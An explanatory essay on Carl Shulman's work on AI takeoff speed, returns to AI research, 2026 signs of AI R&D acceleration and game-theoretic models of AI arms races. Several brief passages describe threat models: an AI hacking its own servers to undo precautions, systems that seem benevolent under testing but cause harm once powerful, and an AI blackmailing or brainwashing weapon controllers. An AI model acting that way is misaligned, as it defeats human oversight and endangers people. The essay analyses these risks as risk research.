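# Carl Shulman on AI Takeoff and Arms Races: Reflective Disequilibrium and Related Papers

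## The blog, the papers and the questions they address

Carl Shulman is a researcher who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), global catastrophes and the long-run future of civilization. In 2011 he was affiliated with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. In early 2012 he was Director of Careers Research at 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on doing good through their careers. He started his personal blog, *Reflective Disequilibrium*, in March 2012.

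Much of Shulman's writing on AI concerns what happens once machines can do AI research themselves. He asks how quickly AI would then improve, whether a state or company a few months ahead of its rivals would gain power over them, and whether competitors could agree to slow down if everyone could see the danger in racing. He has worked on these questions since 2008, mainly outside the blog, in guest posts, conference papers, comments and interviews.

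### Intelligence explosion and takeoff

The British mathematician I. J. Good came up with the starting idea in his 1965 paper "Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine". He imagined a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce better AI systems faster and faster.

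In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned the idea of an intelligence explosion into a step-by-step argument in "The Singularity: A philosophical analysis". He argued that people will build AI at about the human level, that this will lead to AI above the human level, and that this will lead to AI far above it, because a system that is better than people at designing AI can improve on the design that produced it. In his argument, each step holds unless something gets in the way. For example, people might be able to set off an intelligence explosion but decide to restrict or slow the research. Chalmers called obstacles of this kind "motivational defeaters".

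Arms races bear on this condition. In *Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions* (2011), Shulman and Stuart Armstrong, then at the company InhibOx, adopted Chalmers's account of the intelligence explosion and asked whether rivalry between states would overcome the will to hold back. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring overwhelming military power has a reason to press on with research it knows to be dangerous.

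Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff could be slow or fast, and an intelligence explosion could drive it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) describes a "soft takeoff" as one in which many sectors of society adjust together while AI advances by small steps. In a harder takeoff, a single AI project quickly pulls far ahead of the others. The essay's author expected a soft takeoff but did not rule out a hard one. This contrast combines the speed of the change with how widely it is shared, though the two can vary independently. If several developers were closely matched, AI could go from human-level ability to far beyond it in months without any of them leaving the others behind.

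Good's loop begins with a machine that already beats every human at everything. Shulman later described a different starting point, telling 80,000 Hours that technological and economic change will intensify enormously "as AI becomes capable of automating the processes of further improving AI". A system might do much of that work while remaining worse than people at many other things. Speed matters to Shulman because it affects how much time is available for safety work. He said in the same interview that having two years instead of two months for certain safety tasks could make an enormous difference, because in that period an AI might hack the servers it runs on and undo the precautions around it.

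A loop can fit this definition without accelerating. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, extra research labor may only keep progress steady.

### What is on *Reflective Disequilibrium*

Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, whose entries run to 2022, lists 50 posts on the blog's original Blogspot site. The earliest, "Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?", is dated 24 March 2012, and the last two, from October 2020, are about biological catastrophes. Shulman wrote 17 of the 50 posts in 2014. Seven are about migration and six about farmed or wild animals. Other subjects include charity evaluation, discounting, population ethics, nuclear winter and the billionaires on the Forbes list. The longest post for which Rice gives a word count is about migration levies in Singapore and is almost 5,000 words long.

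No title on the list mentions AI takeoff or an AI arms race, though titles are only a rough guide to content. Posts such as "Flow-through effects of innovation through the ages" (2018) and "Experience curves, large populations, and the long run" (2020) at least concern technological change. Shulman apparently has "a giant folder of hundreds of blog post drafts", so the published posts are a poor measure of what he has thought about.

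In June 2026, the directory of the publishing platform Ghost listed a newer site, also called *Reflective Disequilibrium*, with Shulman as its creator and a tagline about the future of technology and society. It is unclear whether this site continues the Blogspot one, because the directory entry has no posts, dates or mention of the older blog.

AI comes up in some of the Blogspot posts on the far future. In "Can catch-up growth take us to the stars?" (17 September 2012), Shulman asked how much research humanity could do if its technology stayed roughly where it was. If the whole world had Sweden's income per person and spent Sweden's share of it on research and development, yearly R&D spending would rise almost eightfold, from $1.276 trillion to $9.9 trillion. Higher crop yields and a vegetarian diet could plausibly feed eight times as many people. Better upbringing and reproductive technologies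 such as embryo selection could easily double average income. Together, these factors would multiply today's research effort more than a hundredfold, and humanity would have about a billion years left on Earth to continue that research.

Shulman conceded that the assumption of frozen technology was unrealistic. He wanted to put the burden of argument on anyone who says that humanity will almost certainly never colonize the galaxy. He said the same reasoning applies to the development of AI more intelligent than people. But the argument allows a billion years, so it has no bearing on whether takeoff would last a decade or a month.

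"Financial returns of interstellar colonization for the sedentary" (20 October 2018) asks whether a civilization that sent self-replicating probes to another star would recover its investment at ordinary interest rates. The answer depends heavily on the rate. At 7% a year, a payment due in a century is worth less than a thousandth of its face value today. Even so, Shulman calculated that a probe traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could harvest enough energy on arrival to comfortably make up for the energy used to send it.

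Shulman wrote that AI and robots might make future interest rates very different from today's. He argued that a robotic economy with plenty of untapped minerals and energy could double its stock of equipment in months, perhaps even weeks or days. Returns on investment at home would be enormous until the economy reached the limits of the Solar System, which would happen soon at that pace. He added that wars and revolutions might become much more frequent if powerful beings thought many times faster than people do.

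Shulman explained the mechanism behind this kind of growth most fully in "Terrestrial solar energy could eventually support extremely large economies and populations" (28 May 2020). He estimated that solar installations over most of the Earth could supply more than a thousand times the energy that civilization now uses. In about a year, a solar panel already produces as much energy as its manufacture used. Recovering the panel's cost takes several times longer, because most of that cost is labor and capital equipment.

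For that reason, cheap solar power does little to make solar power cheaper still. Shulman supposed that energy accounts for 20% of the cost of producing panels. If better panels halve the price of energy, the next panels become 10% cheaper to make. That saving lowers energy prices a little further, which cuts the cost of panels by another 1%. Each round saves about a tenth as much as the one before, so the feedback loop soon stops.

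AI and automation could change this by removing the need for human workers. The energy payback time would then matter far more to how fast the industry could copy itself. Shulman projected that, if past trends continued, this time would fall to a few months once solar supplied a large fraction of current demand, and to weeks or even days at the most extreme scales. To check whether such figures were plausible, he compared them with algae, which can reproduce in eight hours under ideal conditions. He concluded that a thoroughly automated economy, starting from less than ten times today's energy use, would have room to expand its energy output about a hundredfold and might do so very rapidly.

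These passages concern one part of AI takeoff, the growth of physical industry after advanced AI exists. They take the AI for granted, without estimating how fast AI research would speed itself up or discussing a lead over rivals. They come closest to a coordination problem in the 2018 post, where Shulman noted that a colony with no obligations to its founders would be a public good and hence hard to fund. Neither that post nor the 2012 one drew any comments. Shulman made his case about takeoff and arms races mainly elsewhere.

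### The texts outside the blog

Shulman's earliest contribution was to a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In late 2008 they argued, in a long series of blog posts, about whether generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. They nicknamed such rapid self-improvement "foom". Hanson and Yudkowsky later collected the exchange in a book. According to its foreword, Shulman contributed guest posts.

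Shulman's "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias on 22 November 2008, and a companion piece on "evicting" brain emulations followed the next day. A brain emulation is a scanned human brain that runs as a computer program. Emulations matter to takeoff because they would let anyone with a computer turn it into a skilled worker. Hanson had modeled such an economy in 1998 and found that it would double in size in a matter of months.

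The later texts on takeoff and arms races, in order of date, are these:

- July 2009: Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, which he wrote alone for the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy.
- 2010: Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, for the same conference in Munich. Anders Sandberg and Shulman asked what follows if computers become powerful enough for human-level AI before anyone knows how to program it.
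- 2010: several papers on neighboring subjects, among them "Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence", with Joshua Fox, and "Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms".
- 2011: *Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions*, with Armstrong.
- 2013: "Racing to the Precipice", a mathematical model of an AI race by Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Shulman. The journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.
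- 2021: a written discussion with Yudkowsky about the pace of AI progress. In June of the same year Mark Xu published "Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property" on the forum LessWrong, after interviewing Shulman.
- 2023: a long interview in two parts on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The first part covers AI that improves its own hardware and software. The second part includes segments on whether people could coordinate against AI and on using AI to solve coordination problems.
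- Later: the interview with 80,000 Hours.

How much a reader can rely on the exact wording depends on the kind of text. Shulman prepared the papers for conferences and journals, but in the interviews he answered questions aloud, often with round numbers. Xu's post is less direct still, because the wording is Xu's.

The 2009 and 2011 papers are easy to confuse because their titles differ by one word and both compare AI with nuclear weapons. The 2009 paper, by Shulman, starts from a dispute about regulation. Some authors wanted rules to slow AI down, because an intelligence explosion would leave people too little time to deliberate about it or supervise it. Their opponents replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such rules, and some cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman examines where that comparison fails. The 2011 paper, by Shulman and Armstrong,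 focuses on the race itself, including its military stakes and risk of accidents, and discusses arms control afterwards. It deals with races between states, and a reader who commented on the text asked whether a corporate arms race, involving IBM for example, should be considered too.

The public version of the 2011 paper is an extended abstract on the website of the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. It summarizes most of the argument but leaves out the mathematics, a simple game-theoretic model promised "in the full paper". In that model, the risk of accidental catastrophe would depend on the number of competitors, how much luck affects development time, how much speed a competitor gains by accepting more risk, and how strongly the competitors want the first AI to be safe.

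It is unclear whether the full paper was ever published. Rice's timeline does not list it, but this is weak evidence because the timeline also omits the extended abstract. The 2013 race model has the same subject, and both people who wrote the abstract worked on it. The promised model may well have become the 2013 one, but no document found so far confirms or rules this out.

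## How software and hardware limits shape the speed of takeoff

The speed of an intelligence explosion depends partly on how much computing power is available when the first capable AI works. Shulman and Sandberg examined this in 2010, starting from an argument by earlier writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. These writers argued that computers more powerful than a human brain would be cheap within several decades. Programmers would then probably need at most another two decades to write software with broadly human-level abilities, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

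In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post from the day after the two gave their talk, Sandberg called this the "hardware argument". His version has later dates, with cheap human-level processors by about 2040, human-level AI within 30 years of that, and an intelligence explosion by 2070. He found the forecast about processors plausible. He also found the last step, from human-level AI to an explosion, somewhat plausible, because people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast. He thought the middle step, from processors to human-level AI, was the weak one, because having a powerful computer doesn't mean knowing how to make it think.

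### The early case and the late case

Much of the talk dealt with evidence on that middle step. Faster computers had clearly helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use larger datasets. In many other areas the link between hardware and progress was weak, and better software often brought bigger jumps than better hardware. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much.

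Sandberg's explanation was that AI research has to happen in sequence. It depends on rare insights, and on experiments that researchers must finish before they can plan the next ones. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot beat a thousand people working for ten years. If that is right, the world could be software-limited for a long time, with computers good enough for human-level AI but nobody able to program it.

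The speed of takeoff depends on whether hardware or software arrives last. If AI comes as soon as hardware allows, the first system will use nearly all the hardware its developers can afford, leaving little for extra copies. The intelligence explosion can then at first grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If the software comes later, hardware will have kept improving in the meantime. This hardware overhang will let the developers run many copies, or faster or larger versions, almost at once.

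If a fixed budget buys twice as much computing every two years, it buys 2^10, or 1,024, times as much after 20 years. If the software arrives 20 years after a laboratory could first have afforded to run one copy, the laboratory can therefore run 1,024 copies on the first day. If the software had arrived 20 years earlier, the laboratory would have started with one copy and waited two years to run a second. Sandberg concluded that people who are pessimistic about software should expect a late but very sharp takeoff, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth.

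However, the late case depends on extra researchers working in parallel to produce a sudden explosion, even though its premise is that progress was slow because such researchers add little. A thousand copies of an AI would face the same bottleneck as a thousand people. Running one copy a thousand times faster would help more, since it would finish a chain of reasoning sooner, but it would still have to wait for slow experiments. An overhang therefore guarantees a jump in research effort, but the jump in results could be much smaller. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) raises similar doubts about today's "agent swarms", large numbers of AI agents working in parallel.

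### Training leaves an overhang even in the early case

Training a modern AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, but running each copy takes a tiny fraction of that. When training ends, developers can use the same computers to run copies. The early case assumed instead that running the first human-level AI would take about as much computing power as its developers had.

Suppose a cluster trains a model on ten trillion words in 100 days. It processes more than a million words a second, so at ten words a second per copy, it could run roughly 100,000 copies of the model or more. The true number would be higher, because training takes more computation per word than running does. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that the number of copies was probably in the hundreds of thousands for the models of the time, and forecast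 many millions within a few years.

This undercuts the 2010 claim that an early takeoff would start gently. Even if the software arrives the moment hardware allows, the hardware that trained the first human-level system will be able to run many copies of it. But the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Forethought calculated that ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand human experts, at least until the software became more efficient.

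Shulman made a similar estimate in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023). Factories were then producing tens of millions of advanced AI chips a year. Shulman thought that with software as efficient as a person, each chip might do the work of 40 or more existing researchers, which would increase the AI research workforce from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. He did not expect hundreds of millions of AI researchers to appear in a day, because weaker systems would start the intelligence explosion and AI that matches people in every respect would come "deep, deep into" it.

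In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), he had already predicted gradual progress followed by a fast takeoff. He said that hardware had improved quite continuously and that software had advanced at a broadly similar pace, without drastic jumps. He expected AI to create a great deal of economic value before it reached human level. Until then, the weaknesses that kept it from automating AI research would also limit its use in other industries. After that, much of the new labor would go into AI research because it would pay very high wages. He thought broadly human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year.

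### Returns to research

Adding researchers does not guarantee faster progress, because discoveries also get harder to make. In the 2023 interview, Shulman compared the two effects using data on computer chips from the economics paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?". Over the period the paper covers, computing power per dollar rose about a millionfold, while the research workforce needed to sustain that improvement grew 18-fold. Shulman argued that if the chips themselves could do the research, a millionfold increase in computing would easily cover an 18-fold increase in the labor required. He was responding to people who take the 18-fold rise as a sign that progress will run out.

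A millionfold increase in performance is about 20 doublings, and an 18-fold increase in research labor is a little over four, so performance doubled nearly five times for each doubling of research labor. Patel recalled from the same paper that transistor density rose by 35% a year and the number of researchers by 7%, which gives a ratio of about 4.4 (ln 1.35 / ln 1.07). Shulman agreed that the ratio was "four to five".

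This ratio estimates the returns to research, r, which is the number of times performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The chip data give the number of researchers working each year, not their cumulative effort. But if a workforce grows at a steady rate for long enough, its cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so the ratio can still be used to estimate r.

To see how r affects takeoff, suppose that AI does all the research, the amount of hardware is fixed, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month. By the definition of r, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for performance to double, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The AI doing the work is also twice as productive by then, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before.

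At r = 1 this factor is exactly 1, and progress is exponential. Above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. Below 1, each is slower. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 days | 54 days | 73 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 1.4 | 25 days | 20 days | 17 days |
| 4.4 | 18 days | 10 days | 6 days |

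Taken literally, any r above 1 leads to infinite progress in a finite time, which is less than six months for r = 1.4. Physical limits would eventually stop this, and r might fall well before then. Progress can still be fast at first if r is below 1. At r = 0.7, performance would rise about thirtyfold in just under a year before progress became much slower.

The result also depends on treating research labor as the only input that matters. Shulman said that if the work needs other inputs, they eventually become a bottleneck. For AI, the obvious candidate is computing power for experiments, which the calculation holds fixed.

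### Does the figure for chips apply to AI software?

Shulman expected software to drive the intelligence explosion, though his best data were about hardware. A better algorithm can run immediately on every chip already installed, while a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards. The r of 4.4 therefore comes from the slower feedback loop, and r for AI software could be very different.

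For software, Forethought drew on estimates of r by the research group Epoch AI. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems (a kind of logic puzzle). A preliminary analysis suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition. Forethought concluded that r is probably above 1, but most of these estimates are close enough to 1 that a modest measurement error could change the forecast from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

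The growth of training runs may distort estimates of software progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson explains that some algorithms help only a little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. Companies have been increasing the size of their runs, so part of the measured gain from better algorithms is due to more hardware and would be missing in an explosion on fixed hardware.

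Davidson's example uses invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations, and in 2026 trains a better one with three times as many. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new ones look a little over three times as efficient. But they are only 2.5 times as efficient when tested at the 2025 scale. Correcting for this cuts the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore r, by about a quarter. An estimate of 3.5 for r would stay well above 1, but one of 1.4 would drop to just above 1. Davidson thinks the real distortion is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months.

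Computing power can inflate estimates of r in another way, which Shulman touched on in 2023. Researchers with more computers can run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms. An estimate that divides software progress by growth in the number of researchers credits the researchers with progress that came from the extra experiments. Forethought treated the limit on experiments and the months it can take to train each new generation of AI as the two main obstacles to an explosion. But it thought neither would necessarily prevent one, because better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power needed for both experiments and training.

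Naam is much more skeptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he accepts that AI already helps improve AI, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. He also grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the data are poor. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert likewise considers self-improvement real but does not expect it to cause a fast takeoff.

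Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, responded to critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader had argued that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure and finding the data to improve it. Patel replied that AI research has plenty of measurable goals, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He said the main improvements in data have come from better filtering and synthetic data, work that machine learning researchers do and AI could take over.

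He was relying partly on his own experiment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, far below the scale of leading models, and Davidson's point suggests that small runs understate the value of some designs. The reply also doesn't answer Naam's main objection, because it gives reasons to think that AI can do the research but doesn't show that the returns would be high enough.

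The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes a stronger hypothesis, that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who built it. This would require r to be above 1 when AI takes over the research and to stay there through many doublings. If r started at 1.4 and fell below 1 after three or four doublings, progress would be fast for a while and then slow down.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

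In 2023 Shulman said the feedback loop becomes important when AI contributes about as much to AI research as people do, raising their productivity by 50% or 100%. Software progress that used to take eight months might then take four. At least one company may have reached this threshold.

As of August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to Anthropic figures cited in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). These figures measure how much work people hand over to AI, and are only weak evidence of whether progress is faster.

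METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

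This was more than some specialists had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). However, Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

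Even a clear doubling of speed would not show that r is above 1, because handing more tasks to AI raises the pace while the handover lasts, whatever the returns to research are. Testing this requires seeing whether progress keeps accelerating once AI does nearly all the work and hardware grows slowly, and no company has reached that stage.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the handover will lead there. He points to programming, where many teams now have AI write almost all of their code but ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much better off users are. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, but people to remain the bottleneck for the work in between, which is hard to formalize. Shulman thinks that partial automation could be enough, because AI can do the tasks it is good at in enormous quantities. They disagree, in effect,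 about how far large amounts of AI work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of human judgment on the rest.

In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt progress than Shulman did, asked him what would change his mind. Shulman named "huge kinks in loss graphs" for programming or competition mathematics, if they came from a single discovery with much bigger effects than past advances and not from larger inputs. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found a kink of roughly this kind at OpenAI. On a sample of the company's own code, loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

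It is unclear whether a single discovery caused the bend in the curve. The curve plots loss against release date, so it does not show how much of the fall came from larger training runs. Several modest improvements in quick succession could also have bent the curve, as could faster research with AI assistance, which Shulman's feedback model would predict. The loss figures alone cannot separate these explanations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out that this kind of loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn such things as solving science problems and writing code.

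## Why a small lead could be decisive and make racing dangerous

If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could be worth years of progress. Shulman and Armstrong based their 2011 argument about arms races on this point. If a state started an intelligence explosion during a few months of sole access to advanced AI, its rivals could end up many technological generations behind.

Suppose a state is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and AI lets it do research at 20 times the normal speed. By the time the rival reaches the point where the leader's explosion began, the leader has made ten years of ordinary progress, or five generations of military technology if each generation normally takes two years.

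Shulman and Armstrong doubted that any one generation of technology would be decisive against the one just before it. A country slightly behind in combat drones, for instance, can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They thought a lead of many generations was much more likely to let the leader safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals.

They pointed to the atomic bomb to show that a government could get far enough ahead. The United States held its first nuclear test in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Soviet Union was four years behind even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, and Britain was seven years behind although it had formally taken part. At 20 times normal speed, a four-year lead would equal 80 years of progress. But a bomb needs rare materials and large plants, so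 these delays may be a poor guide to software, which is much easier to copy.

### Could a rival catch up?

A rival's own intelligence explosion would not by itself close the gap with the leader. If the rival follows the same path six months later, it stays six months behind, and the gap equals the progress the leader made in the last six months. At a steady 20 times normal speed, the gap stays at ten years of normal progress. It grows if progress accelerates and shrinks if progress slows.

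Copying the leader's technology would help the rival more. Shulman and Armstrong expected the outcome to depend on how fast the leader advances compared with how fast its technology spreads. If espionage or published research cut the rival's delay from six months to three, the gap would fall to five years of progress, or two and a half generations.

The leader also has to turn designs into weapons. Suppose a weapon normally takes two years to design and one year to manufacture. At 20 times normal speed, the design takes about five weeks, but if factories work at their old pace, manufacturing still takes a year, twice as long as the lead. The fast-growing robotic economy that Shulman described on his blog might avoid this delay, but the leader would have to build that economy first.

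The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would defeat nuclear deterrence, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks. Fearon argues that a disarming strike would need an enormous number of things to go right on the first attempt, with no way to test the plan realistically. He adds that the defender could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks and, if the attacker built a very good missile shield, smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance.

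Fearon admits that he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. Five generations of unfamiliar technology might bring such a capability. He replies that if one may imagine any capability that physics allows, the threats are endless and there is no sensible way to choose a policy. This is a fair point about policy, but it doesn't show that a very large lead would be harmless.

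Even a leader that could disarm its rivals would have to choose to do so. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks supporters of racing what the winner would do with a lead of a year or two over China. It could sabotage Chinese AI programs by hacking, or lobby the United Nations to ban them and approve air strikes. It could also share the technology, or just enjoy fast economic growth until China deployed its own systems. Gwern suspects governments would choose an easier stopgap over any drastic plan. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not use force to stay the only one. Shulman and Armstrong thought an intelligence explosion would let the leader keep a monopoly with far less money and far fewer deaths. That would make drastic action more tempting, but the leader would still have to take it within months.

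### How large the leads are in 2026

The leading American developers are close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 23 October that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of AI ability, while Google's best scored 166. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI, which compiles the index, had found that an average gap of 8 points corresponded to a lag of about four months. At that rate, Google was roughly six weeks behind.

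The best evidence on the gap between the United States and China comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The strongest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December it was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, when the lag was 52 days.

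Other measures give different results. Willison reported another index on which Kimi scored 55, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google (both 53) and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (58). But in cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model of October six to seven months behind. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private benchmarks may be the better guide.

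A 93-day lead would be worth about five years of progress if research ran at 20 times normal speed. METR's tentative estimate implies a rate of 1.8 times normal speed with AI assistance at Anthropic, which makes the same lead worth five and a half months. Today's leads would therefore become decisive in the way Shulman and Armstrong described only if research accelerated much more than it has so far.

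Comparisons of public models may also understate the leads. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a state that wanted to exploit an intelligence explosion would have good reason to keep its best system secret. Secrecy could also widen the gap. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say that part of China's AI capability comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). A leader that kept its best model in-house would prevent others from distilling it, though spies might still steal the model.

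Some doubt that coming first is worth so much. The economist Jason Furman expects it to matter only in some areas, as Sweet (2026) reports in *Who'll win AI race?*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the gains, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that expectations can be destabilizing even when they are wrong. A state that feared a disarming strike might attack first, even if such a strike was technically impossible.

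### Why each side would cut safety

The second step of the 2011 argument is that the winner of the race would get most of the benefits, but an accidental AI catastrophe would threaten everyone. If a precaution delays a project by three months and makes a global disaster one percentage point less likely, the state that takes it bears all the disadvantages of the delay, including a higher chance of losing the race, while most of the people it protects live in other countries. Each state may therefore skip precautions that all of them would be better off taking.

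Shulman and Armstrong gave examples of how speed and safety could conflict. Running AI systems faster or in more copies speeds up research but leaves people unable to supervise it in detail. Systems that make decisions at that pace also need very general decision rules, which make their behavior harder to predict. Testing might not reveal the problem, because a system could appear benevolent while weak and cause harm once powerful.

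They also expected the states with the most optimistic or cavalier view of the danger to be more likely to take the lead. This could happen even if everyone was honest. If five governments estimate the risk and their errors average out to zero, the one that underestimates it most will be the most willing to drop precautions, so the leader's estimate will probably be too low.

Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their calculations made this look extremely improbable. Shulman and Armstrong therefore concluded that the case is weak evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a larger risk. However, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) cites Daniel Ellsberg's account that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after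 it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this conflict as a simple game between n teams. Each team has a skill level, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to m, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

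A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The value of m sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At m = 1, dropping every precaution adds as much to a team's score as the difference between the least and most skilled teams possible. At higher values of m, cutting safety gains a team less.

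In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, so that each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, there are two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, because the AI works with probability s and a rival's success is worth e less than the team's own. The gain is therefore εse/m.
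- In the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The loss is ε/n.

At equilibrium these are equal, so se/m = 1/n, which gives

s = m/(ne),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With m = 1 and e = 1, teams in a two-team race choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. In a five-team race they choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making its own AI unsafe. Lowering enmity to e = 0.5 helps a great deal, with teams choosing full safety in a two-team race and 0.4 in a five-team race.

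### When knowing more is worse

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at e = 1:

| Range of skill (m) | Teams | Nobody's skill known | Only own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
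| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

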